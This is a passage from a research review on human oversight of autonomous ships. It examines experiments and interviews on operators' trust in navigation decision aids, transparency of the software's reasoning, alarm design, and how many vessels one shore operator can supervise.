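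The figure made no significant difference. Students who saw it followed 75% of the turn advice, the others followed 72%, and the ships passed at similar distances in both groups. When the advice was wrong, students with the figure followed it 61% of the time and those without it 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The students' trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

The figures themselves may be part of the reason:

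| Scenarios | Confidence shown | Advice actually right | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence shown varied by only 15 percentage points, while actual reliability varied by about 41. A student who saw "77%" could not have known that such advice was never wrong. Even the lowest figure was well above 50%, so a student with no better information should still have followed the advice.

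The researchers had expected students to follow the aid's advice more often in hard scenarios, but they followed it less. The researchers infer that students learned from the feedback after each scenario that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems. If so, the confidence figure added little information. Operators at sea rarely get such feedback. If the container ship turns and passes safely, nobody learns whether the other turn would have been better.

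When the aid was wrong, students who followed its advice passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. This is difficult to explain, because if wrong advice brought the ships closer together, the students who followed it should have passed at the shorter distance. The researchers defined errors by the combined score, however, so a "wrong" turn could still have been the safer one. The study is therefore more useful as evidence about compliance than about safety.

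A larger experiment also found no overall benefit from confidence information. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the advice was labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60% accuracy. When the label was "somewhat" confident, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They used the labels to decide how often to agree, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not change.

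Confidence displays have worked better when low confidence meant the advice was probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who saw the confidence display accepted less wrong advice than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which would be the correct choice three times out of four. A ship's planner is unlikely to offer a manoeuvre it rates as probably wrong, so its operators would seldom have such an easy choice.

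### Reasons that help people say no

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the adviser's reasoning students could see. In half of the missions, bar graphs showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If it had left out the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, so a student who checked the graph against the map could find the mistake.

With the graphs, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity improved because they overruled fewer good recommendations, and their bias towards agreeing grew. For a ship, this would mean fewer needless takeovers but just as many bad turns that nobody stopped. If bad turns are the main danger, a display like this would make operators more efficient without making the ship much safer.

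The US Army Research Laboratory had earlier found a case in which reasons did help people reject bad advice. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 people recruited through a university. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions. Over three missions, software recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. The researchers measured complacency by the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

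In each experiment, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed route, and the explanations were longer and described how the software had weighed each hazard. The sensitivity figures below are rough calculations from the group averages.

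| Experiment and display | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Rated trust (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| First: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| First: reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 61.6 |
| Second: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 51.0 |
| Second: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 51.8 |
| Second: reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 52.0 |

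In the first experiment, people who saw the reason accepted about a third as much wrong advice as those who did not, and rejected hardly any more of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. This was probably because they could check the reason against messages from a commander, which said whether a hazard was still present. A participant who read that the software was avoiding a hazard could recall that the commander had just reported it clear. Tatasciore's students had to recheck the software's scoring, which takes more work. On a ship, the reason "giving way to the vessel on the starboard bow" is useful in the same way as in the first experiment if the operator can find that vessel on a camera.

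Adding the age of the information undid much of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think participants deferred to the software because they did not know whether a four-hour-old report was still good enough to act on. The same problem could arise in remote operation centres, where hazard analysts recommend showing the age of data. A time stamp on a frozen video is easy to interpret, but one on a weather report may not be, so the display may also have to show when the information is too old to use.

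In the second experiment, giving reasons made no significant difference. Even without them, people accepted only one wrong recommendation in six. But they also rejected almost a third of the right ones, so their sensitivity was close to that of the group without reasons in the first experiment. The extra map information seems to have made people more sceptical in general, which could be mistaken for a reduction in complacency if one counted only the wrong advice they accepted. The comparison is tentative because different people took part in the two experiments.

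### Hidden reasoning and the trust deficit

These experiments only partly support the claim that hidden reasoning makes people trust a system too little. Trust rose with transparency in the studies by Mercado and colleagues and by Tatasciore and colleagues. In the first convoy experiment, however, the group that made the best decisions gave the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those of the group that also saw the age of the information. People who saw no reasons relied on the advice too much, accepting more than half of it when it was wrong. The students in the ship task relied on their aid too little, overruling it even though it was usually right.

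The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people can find it harder to tell good advice from bad when a system gives no reasons. Whether they then accept too much or too little advice depends on factors such as a familiar rule, their workload or how often they have seen the system fail. A designer who tries to raise trust may be solving the wrong problem, because more compliance helps only when the advice is right.

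These experiments provide little evidence of how professional navigators would behave. Most participants were students, and those in the ship task had only one other vessel to avoid and were not responsible for a real ship. Navigators know the rules far better and may have firm opinions about automation, although their statements about trust are no more reliable a guide to their behaviour than students' questionnaire answers are to theirs.

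Another obstacle is the rate of wrong advice, which ranged from one in eight to one in three in these studies, whereas a commercial planner might be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose the selective operator from the earlier example, who rejects 80% of wrong advice and about 4% of right advice, supervised such a planner. For every 1,000 recommendations, the operator would reject about 44 right ones and, on average, 0.8 wrong ones. Almost every intervention would be a mistake, and an operator who noticed this might reasonably stop intervening.

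Another difference is that people in the ship and convoy tasks had to respond to each recommendation, whereas software that steers an autonomous ship carries out its plan unless the operator steps in. An operator who is looking at another ship when the turn begins therefore accepts the advice without reading it.

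## Simulator studies of operators supervising ships from shore

An on-screen explanation is useful only if the operator is looking at the right ship when it appears. Researchers have therefore built simulated control rooms in which people watch one or more ships and respond when something goes wrong. This is closer to the real job than judging single pictures or recommendations, but most of the studies are small, and in several, poor performance could have more than one cause.

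### Five people in the MUNIN control room

MUNIN was a European Union project on unmanned bulk carriers for deep-sea voyages. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) reports two days of trials in which four master mariners and a ship's engineer ran the project's prototype control room.

The operator monitored six ships from one workstation. Each ship had a dashboard with nine panels, and a green, yellow or red flag on each panel showed whether anything was wrong. Yellow meant the operator should pay attention, and red meant act at once. To find the cause, the operator opened the panel and went through increasingly detailed readings, or checked the chart, weather and steering displays. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who called in a captain or an engineer. The captain made the final decision, as on a conventional ship.

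The mariners took turns as operator and captain, and a member of the project played the supervisor. After about two hours of preparation, they worked through five scenarios. Two were engine-room faults. The others were a failure of the rerouting software in worsening weather, an encounter with a ship that did not follow the COLREGs, and a port approach in which the captain steered through a channel by joystick and handed the ship to a crew who had come aboard.

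Problems often began with the alarms. Sometimes the system gave no alarm when it should have, and sometimes the operator almost overlooked one. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," one participant said. Video recordings showed that an operator busy with several tasks did miss one. Participants who noticed a problem found it hard to check. They wanted camera pictures and sound from the ship, because ashore "we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines".

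The flags also showed little about how fast a problem was growing. Some operators sensed that a yellow flag would turn red, but others did not realise that the situation was urgent. Badly chosen thresholds delayed some alarms, which put the operators under severe stress. Man and colleagues conclude that alarms ashore should come earlier than alarms on a bridge and should show the trend. An officer on the bridge has usually watched the problem develop, while an operator ashore may know nothing about it before the alarm. However, earlier alarms will include more for problems that never become serious, and these will accumulate across six ships.

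Operators also differed in how soon they asked for help. During an engine failure, the operator knew that he lacked the expertise and soon called for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage and later admitted, "I called the captain late." He had no rule for when to call. The captain had to make the decision but arrived knowing nothing about the encounter. The operator and then the captain each needed time to understand the situation. A better display at the operator's desk would have helped the captain only if the captain could see it and had time to read it.

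The trials are good evidence that these failures can happen to experienced seafarers, but not of how often they happen. Only five people took part, parts of the software were unfinished, and some of the faults were ordinary bugs. Man and colleagues judged situation awareness from recordings and interviews rather than with a test such as SAGAT. Nobody faced the same events on a ship's bridge, so the trials also cannot separate the trouble caused by distance from that caused by the alarms or by having six ships to watch.

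Later researchers have studied parts of the problem separately. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), for example, evaluates two systems meant to help operators on shore stay aware of the engine room, which studies of navigation tend to leave out.

### What a narrow camera view leaves out

Cameras are the obvious response to the complaint that operators cannot see the ship's surroundings. The simulator test mentioned earlier compared radar alone with radar plus a narrow camera view. It suggests that such a view can change how an operator manoeuvres, though not necessarily for the better.

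Suppose the container ship in the crossing encounter has one forward camera, which covers 30 degrees on either side of the bow. The other ship starts about 40 degrees to starboard. If both ships hold their course and speed, the other ship enters the camera's view after almost 12 minutes, when it is 1.4 nautical miles away and less than five minutes from the closest point of approach. Until then, the radar shows a ship on the starboard bow while the camera shows an empty sea. An operator who finds video more convincing than radar symbols could be worse off with the camera than without it.

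To find out whether cameras help, researchers have to test what operators know as well as how they steer. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues used SAGAT to measure remote operators' situation awareness. When the camera view is narrow, the most useful SAGAT questions would be about ships just outside it. An operator with a camera might answer more questions correctly about ships ahead and fewer about ships to the side, and an average score would hide this difference.

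### One ferry or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a 32-person experiment on five possible influences on operator performance. Half of the participants were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. They supervised either one or three simulated copies of the canal ferry *milliAmpere2*. They watched for either 5 or 30 minutes before the critical event and then had either 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision. Half had a decision support system. Each participant dealt first with an event that the automation detected and then with one they had to detect themselves.

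Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked decision support. Those who had watched for 30 minutes were more bored, but this had only minor effects on their performance. Both the navigators and the gamers had skills that carried over to the task, and neither group did better overall.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a collision scenario from this experiment in more detail. The ferry crosses the canal at 3 knots. When a boat comes within 40 metres, the ferry slows to a stop to let it pass. This is the right response to that boat, but it leaves the ferry in the path of another boat approaching at about 5 knots. If the operator does nothing, the second boat hits the ferry. The researchers started the second boat about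 50 or 150 metres from the point of collision to give participants 20 or 60 seconds before the collision.

In this analysis, the decision support was only a message to the operator to take over because the encounter was beyond the ferry's limits. The table shows how many participants took over before the boats would have collided.

| Ferries supervised | Warning | In time, 20-second window | In time, 60-second window |
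|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three | No | 0% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues give no standard effect sizes, but these can be estimated roughly from the table. If every combination counts equally, 38% of takeovers were too late with a 20-second window and none were with a 60-second window. The share was 31% with three ferries and 6% with one. It was also 31% without the warning and 6% with it.

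The averages don't show how much the effects depended on the time available. When participants had 60 seconds, neither the extra ferries nor the missing warning made anyone too late. When they had 20 seconds, either one alone made a quarter of them late, and the two together made everyone late. This fits the earlier takeover time budget, in which missing information does little harm until it uses up the margin. It also suggests that a warning helps most when an operator has several vessels, because the operator may be looking at a different one when the trouble starts.

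Even when operators took over in time, a boat was sometimes already very close. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. In their statistical model of the results, the probability of an adequate takeover was 69% when operators had 60 seconds to take over and 20% when they had 20 seconds.

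### What 32 people can establish

Five factors with two settings each make 32 possible combinations, so there was on average one participant per combination. Each factor still splits the whole group in half, so the researchers can estimate the effect of time, for example, by comparing everyone who had 20 seconds with everyone who had 60. With 16 people in each half, however, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

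The evidence is stronger for some of the five factors than for others. For the time participants took to take over, Cheng and colleagues report p-values, which show how likely a difference at least this large would be if the factor had no effect. The p-value was below 0.0001 for available time, 0.007 for the warning and 0.035 for the number of ferries. The researchers ran 25 such tests, five factors against five measures of performance, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by luck. The effect of available time is very unlikely to be luck, and the evidence for the warning is fairly convincing. The evidence for the number of ferries is the weakest of the three and is also hard to interpret. Participants with three ferries had 15 other boats to monitor, while those with one had fewer than ten, so the extra traffic may have caused some of the harm.

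Conclusions about combinations of factors need even more caution. An experiment of this size can detect whether one factor changes the effect of another only if the difference is about twice as large as the one needed for a single factor. If the groups were equal, each percentage in the table above is based on four people. When none of four people take over in time, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Groups of four would give six late takeovers, but Cheng and colleagues report ten collisions before takeover, so the groups may have been unequal or the two counts may cover different sessions.

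Such results are fragile. The 2023 version of *Human factor influences* reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in favour of the gamers, but the 2024 version omits this claim. Veitch (2023) published the raw data, so other researchers can check how much the conclusions depend on the choice of analysis.

Neither group excelled, but navigators and gamers may still differ as operators. With 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. Moving a small ferry out of the way with a joystick also probably suits gamers better than judging a crossing between large ships in fog would.

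The small effect of boredom is harder to reconcile with theory, which predicts that supervisors gradually lose track of the situation. Cheng and colleagues found statistical links between monitoring time and some measures, including how close the boats came after takeover, but longer monitoring did not consistently worsen performance. Among those who had 20 seconds and avoided an immediate collision, half of the people who had watched for 30 minutes then kept both boats at a safe distance, compared with none of those who had watched for 5 minutes. These groups were very small, so the result does not show that boredom helps.

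The effect may also have been small for other reasons. Thirty minutes is about when Bainbridge expected visual attention to start failing, and a watch at sea lasts for hours. The researchers also required participants to keep watching the screens, while an operator on a real night watch might be answering email, and they made sure participants could see and hear the takeover request. Both choices were sensible for studying what people do after an alarm, but they ruled out the missed alarms that caused trouble in the MUNIN trials.

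The experiment also measured awareness less directly than performance, using only interviews afterwards to assess whether participants had noticed the danger. None of the five factors had a significant effect on this measure. Participants with three ferries may have taken over late because they had not seen the second boat, or because they had seen it but needed time to switch to the right ferry. A better traffic display would help if they had not seen the boat, and a quicker way of switching would help if they had.

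### Two agents at once

An experiment that varied both the number of ships and the transparency of their software could show whether explanations make up for divided attention. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) varied both, but in separate experiments with different students.

The students worked with two kinds of software agent. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and the student checked the recommendation against late-arriving information. The other kept a vessel on a set path, and the student watched four readings and decided whether to leave it alone, monitor it more closely or take over. In the experiment on the number of agents, 12 students handled either one agent at a time or two at once. The total number of tasks was the same in both conditions, so any difference came from handling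 two agents at once.

In the transparency experiment, 22 students used displays at two levels of the SAT model. At the lower level, they saw what the agent recommended or which readings were abnormal. At the higher level, they also saw how the agent had scored the vehicles or an analysis of the abnormal readings. The table shows results averaged over the two kinds of agent. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

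| Measure | One agent | Two agents | Partial eta squared | Less transparent | More transparent | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.8 | 48.3 | 0.82 | 42.1 | 36.4 | 0.46 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 25.0 | 16.6 | 0.63 | 17.5 | 22.6 | 0.46 |
| Self-rated loss of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 | 0.76 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 0.26 |

These effects are large, partly because each student worked under every condition and so could be compared with themselves. Xu and colleagues report accuracy only for the transparency experiment, where it rose from about 75% to 82%.

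Transparency lowered workload by 5.7 points and a second agent raised it by 8.5, but the experiments do not show how much of that rise transparency would offset, because its effect may depend on the number of agents. Explanations might help more when people have two agents, because there is more to work out, or less, because there is no time to read them. Testing this would require the same people to supervise one agent and two, with and without explanations.

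The gain from transparency may also have come from software doing part of the student's job, because the more transparent display analysed the vessel's readings. That should reduce workload whether or not the student understands the software better. The awareness scores are also weak evidence, because they come from SART self-ratings.

A less expected result was that students who watched two different kinds of agent rated their awareness lower than those who watched two of the same kind (15.1 compared with 18.2). When they handled one agent at a time, mixing the kinds made no significant difference to awareness. If this holds for ships, supervising two identical ferries is easier than supervising a ferry and a tanker, and a limit based only on the number of ships would not account for that difference.

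Some more realistic fleet simulations do not test the limits of one person. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, had 12 naval professionals operate a future frigate with four uncrewed vessels and compared two ways of working. Because the participants worked as a team in linked simulators, their performance would not show how many of the vessels a single operator could supervise.

### Six ships in sixty minutes

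The idea that one operator could supervise six ships goes back to the MUNIN project. Porathe, who took part in the project, explains that this ratio applied to the open ocean with very little traffic. Operators would have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. Schedules would mix these duties so that nobody spent a whole shift on quiet crossings. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an operator with six ships gives each about ten minutes an hour.

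That fills the hour, so each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. At 12 knots, it covers 10 nautical miles in that period. Another ship approaching head-on at the same speed could start 20 miles away and meet it by the operator's next visit. The crossing encounter described earlier takes 16 minutes. If it is equally likely to start at any moment, there is a 57% chance that it begins and ends between visits.

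With shorter visits of one minute per ship, each ship would go unwatched for only five minutes and cover one mile in that time, and the operator would see every 16-minute encounter at least twice. But the operator has to reassess the ship's situation at each visit. If this takes 20 seconds, it uses a third of a one-minute visit but only 3% of a ten-minute one. The takeover budget included two minutes just to take in the traffic, and if every visit required that, one-minute visits would be useless. Man and Persson, who examine remote operation centres for electric ferries, also list switching between vessels among the job's demands.

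A single alarm causes further problems. Suppose the operator visits ships 1 to 6 in order, starting on the hour. At 20 minutes past, when ship 3 is due, ship 1 raises an alarm that takes 20 minutes to handle. The operator can then catch up in several ways.

| What the operator does after the alarm | Effect on the schedule | Longest time a ship goes unwatched | Distance covered at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
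| Moves every later visit back | It stays 20 minutes late | 70 minutes | 14 miles |
| Skips ships 3 and 4 | It is on time at once | 110 minutes | 22 miles |
| Halves the visits to ships 3 to 6 | It is on time after 20 minutes | 70 minutes | 14 miles |

Halving the visits looks best, although the operator then makes four hurried checks straight after an emergency, perhaps while still thinking about it. When the schedule has no spare time, even a rare alarm takes time from another ship. With five ships, the operator would have ten spare minutes an hour, enough for one 20-minute alarm every two hours.

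Two alarms can also overlap. If each ship raises an alarm once a day on average, at random times, there is about a 7% chance that one of the other five will raise one during a 20-minute alarm. The chance is much higher if the alarms share a cause, such as a storm or a failure of satellite positioning. A centre could have a colleague take over the other ships, but the colleague would know as little about them as the captain in the MUNIN trials knew about the collision.

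The concept could still be safe, because the software on each ship keeps watch between visits, and Porathe thinks a mature system should run automatically 99% of the time. But the visits offer little protection against hazards the software misses. They might reveal a slow change, such as a rise in engine temperature, but most fast encounters would be over before the next visit. The six-ship concept therefore depends on the software detecting trouble and on the operator's ability to respond to an alarm from a ship they last saw almost an hour earlier.

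### A display for getting back into the loop

To address the last problem, Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display, the alarm screen introduced earlier, which opens automatically when a ship signals that it needs help. Porathe's 2021 paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, illustrates the idea with a crossing encounter.

A solid green line on the chart shows the planned turn, next to a figure for how certain the software is. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that the COLREGs allow, and yellow and red lines show manoeuvres that break them. The operator changes the plan by clicking on a line. This may be easier than steering by hand, a skill Porathe doubts operators will still have after a long time ashore. The display would also have suited the deck officers described earlier who wanted to agree with other ships on a manoeuvre that broke a rule,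 since it includes such options.

The display supports decisions about the next one to ten minutes, and the software must handle anything faster. The software always has a plan and may already be carrying it out when the alarm sounds, so the ship remains under control while the operator catches up. The software should also track whether the operator is watching, busy with another ship or away from the desk, so that it can estimate how long a response will take. Porathe calls these states operator readiness levels.

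This design would address several of the failures in the MUNIN trials. The countdown shows how urgent the situation is, which a coloured flag does not, and a captain who arrives late could read the same summary. But the display depends on the software's diagnosis, and it never opens if the software does not detect a problem. The software on the ferry in the canal could probably have reported why the ferry had stopped for the first boat, but the operator needed to know about the second.

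Neither paper reports a test of the display. The 2021 paper is desk research, and the pandemic prevented Porathe from interviewing users or holding focus groups. The 2023 paper is also a concept paper and illustrates the display with a sketch. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* reports that Jooyoung Park, a doctoral candidate at NTNU's Shore Control Lab, similarly calls for interfaces that give operators a clear "situation at a glance".

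The special display would be straightforward to test in a simulator. Participants would work on one ship until another raised an alarm, half with the special display and half with the normal screens. The researchers would measure the time to a correct decision, since a display that offers a ready-made plan could make people faster simply because they accept the plan. For the same reason, the software's diagnosis would have to be wrong in some trials. The display would be worth having if it saved time when the diagnosis was right without making people much worse at noticing when it was wrong.

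### Emergencies and lost connections

Most of these experiments end when the ship has avoided a collision, but an operator ashore may also have to deal with a fire or a person in the water. According to Zhang and colleagues, unsafe operator actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) compared the response on a small passenger ferry when the only crew member on board worked alone and when an operator ashore could help. The remote operator relieved the crew member of some tasks but needed better awareness of the situation. This arrangement is more favourable than full remote operation, because the crew member could still look over the side.

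In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise on an uncrewed autonomous river ferry, with people playing the remote operator and the passengers. The exercise involved a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and the loss of the connection to shore. When the connection fails, the operator loses the cameras, the sensor readings, any explanations from the software and the ability to intervene, all at once.

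Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's software in the control room to cover short interruptions in the link. The copy receives the same data as the original until the link fails, then continues from the last known situation and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. This works as long as nothing unexpected happens. If another ship making 12 knots turns by 30 degrees just after the link fails, the copy will show it in the wrong place by about 190 metres after one minute and half a mile after five. The display would have to label the simulated picture clearly as an estimate, because a picture that looked live would create a new transparency gap.

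### Measuring load from the body

If a centre could detect when its operators were overloaded, it could move ships to someone else or simplify the displays. Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025), in *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, studied whether brain and body signals could reveal overload. Thirty people, nearly all students, played the falling-block game Tetris rather than using a ship simulator, while also switching off alarms as fast as they could. The researchers chose Tetris because it demands quick decisions and planning ahead but needs little training.

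Each person played an easy game, a hard game and one that grew steadily harder, each for four minutes. They did best in the easy game and worst in the hard one. Brain activity, measured with light sensors (fNIRS), generally rose with workload up to a point, then fell, possibly because people were tired or had given up. Heart and skin measurements showed little difference in stress between the games, although people enjoyed the hard game less and rated their own performance in it lower.

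The fall in brain activity is a problem for the adaptive displays that Zhang and colleagues propose, because the same reading could come from an operator who has little to do or from one who is overwhelmed and has stopped trying. A system that misclassified an overwhelmed operator as idle might assign them another ship. In the Tetris experiment, the researchers could tell the difference from the scores because the players were constantly making moves. A supervisor whose ships are steering themselves takes almost no actions, so there is no performance measure to check the signal against until something goes wrong.

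## What navigators and operators report

Operators may be able to say what they wanted to know and could not find out, which brain and heart signals cannot show. Researchers have asked students, ships' officers, engineers and a few people who operate uncrewed vessels. These people raised problems that an experimenter might never think to test, such as no longer being able to smell burning insulation. Their answers are weaker evidence that supplying the missing information would help, because people don't always know what makes them perform better.

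### People who have run uncrewed vessels

For *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 people about an uncrewed vessel that surveys a stretch of coast in parallel lines while an operator supervises it from a remote centre. Seven had operated such vessels and four knew them from development, trials or certification, though a later chapter of the thesis says that five had no operating experience. Six of the operators had averaged 288 hours of operating experience, about seven weeks of full-time work.

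The operators missed ship sense. One said that without motion, sound or vibration it was hard to tell when a vessel was "unhappy". The operators also found it hard to check a suspicious reading. The same operator explained that on a normal ship "you phone up the engineer", who may find that the engine is fine and the temperature sensor is broken. An operator ashore has to decide whether to believe the sensor.

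When participants described losing trust, the cause was usually a fault. One vessel had thruster and communication failures at random intervals, and nobody could find the cause. When another vessel's AIS failed, its operator began to doubt the other information the vessel was sending. Some participants had lost contact with a vessel, and in some cases it then hit a navigation buoy. One operator had taken a vessel through an anchorage with cameras that were "useless", trusting nothing on the screens, and recalled being "the most stressed I've ever been professionally". Missing information, low trust and high workload occurred together in that case, so the account doesn't show the effect of each.

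Lynch turned the interviews into design principles and counted the quotes that supported each one. Twenty-seven quotes supported the principle that operators need several sources to check against one another, and only one supported the principle that a collision-avoidance system should show which object it is avoiding and why. These operators apparently worried far more about whether the data were right than about why the software acted as it did. But the count exaggerates the difference, because one talkative person can supply several quotes and a vessel that follows a planned survey route makes few surprising turns to explain.

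### Alarms and engine rooms on electric ferries

This research has covered engineers' views less than navigators'. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited drive-on ferries and shore centres, mostly in the Nordic countries. They observed and interviewed 44 professionals, of whom 27 had a background in navigation and 17 were engineers or technical experts.

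The engineers said they often heard or smelled a developing fault before any reading crossed an alarm threshold. Moving them ashore would therefore remove their earliest warning and leave them with the alarms, which they had a low opinion of. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, engineers described power failures that set off hundreds of alarms at once. One remote operation centre had up to 13 screens at a workstation, and its systems worked in different ways.

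Participants expected the workload to grow with the number of ships. One company imagined two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six vessels. Several experts and mariners worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies what is true of one ship to another. An operator who has just dealt with a ferry whose battery is nearly full might assume that the next ferry also has enough charge to wait for a berth. More information about each ship might not prevent this mistake and could make it more likely.

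Some navigators doubted that remote centres would work, because automatic chargers and alarms were already unreliable. Man and Persson treat other incidents as examples of too much trust. In these, automation switched modes without an alarm while a ferry was approaching its berth, and the crew had to react. Participants blamed such mismatches partly on not knowing what a system was doing, why, or what it would do next. The crew in these incidents were on board, so distance was not the cause, which is good evidence that hidden behaviour is a problem in its own right.

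Man and Persson don't report how many of the 44 raised each problem, and they acknowledge that some findings describe what people expect of future centres. People already experience the false alarms, but the carryover effect between ferries is mostly a prediction.

### The Antwerp survey

Seafarers may feel differently about an assistant that advises them than about software that replaces them. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and professionals online through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 166 people opened the survey and 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of the bridge during a shift.

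Respondents imagined being a ship's master called late to the bridge. They looked at still images of the chart and the traffic and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and scores for how much rudder and speed had influenced it. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second added four vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. After each scenario, respondents filled in one questionnaire about trust and another about the explanations.

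Respondents' trust in the assistant was lukewarm. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about positive statements. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the scenarios (p = 0.936), though the paper gives the same figure for the questionnaire's internal consistency in the second scenario, so one of the two may be a misprint. The researchers describe trust as stable, but the assistant gave correct advice in both scenarios, so respondents had little reason to change their minds. A sensor failure in the second scenario would have tested that stability better.

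The survey also cannot show whether the explanations affected trust, although this was one of its research questions. Respondents rated their trust on a five-point scale only after seeing the explanations, and nobody used the assistant without them, so there is no baseline for measuring a rise or fall in trust.

A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, showed that the eight questions about explanations measured at least three different things. A single score for "explanation quality" would therefore mix separate opinions. For example, people who agreed that the assistant was "very predictable" tended to give lower ratings on other questions. An experienced captain may have meant that the assistant only stated the obvious, although predictability is usually a virtue in automation. The abstract says that the explanation ratings were more sensitive to the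 scenario than trust was, but the results section reports no significant difference for either.

In their written comments, respondents liked that the assistant might save time and give young officers more confidence. They worried about faulty sensors, false satellite signals and traffic in which one encounter leads to the next. They also feared over-reliance. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Respondents mostly said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence that they judged independently, because the correct advice generally matched what they had already decided.

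The 100 people who left the survey early may have been less interested in the technology, or less patient with it, than those who stayed. This could help explain why the results are more positive than those of a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports that captains and mates on Norwegian ships doubted the technical safety of autonomous ships, and that the study found 12 reasons for their low trust. The difference in subject also matters, because the Antwerp assistant left the master in command, whereas an autonomous ship might not have a master on board.

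### What seven students wanted explained

Surveys with still images cannot show how people react to advice when a collision is a minute or two away. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* came closer by using a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a whole ship's bridge. The navigators were seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. Andreas Madsen and his co-researchers told them they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships run by AI. When a ship raised an alert, the student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre.

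The "AI" was a mock-up whose suggested routes had been drawn in advance by an experienced navigator. The ship followed these routes unless the student intervened. The display showed the route without the reasons for it. In four of the eight scenarios, the suggested route was deliberately poor but would not have caused a collision. Afterwards, the students answered questions by marking a point on a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

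| Question | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy was the system? | 58 | 32–71 |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44 | 16–75 |
| How easy was it to understand how it reached its suggestion? | 59 | 21–78 |
| How well did you understand how it built its picture of the situation? | 40 | 11–69 |
| How important is it to understand its reasoning? | 87 | 65–100 |

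The students valued the reasoning highly, but said they often managed without it because the traffic and the COLREGs made the suggestion obvious in simple encounters. Five of the seven found suggestions much harder to understand when more than one ship was involved. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students misread the suggested route even though they could see all of it. It seemed to cut in front of both ships, but it passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second.

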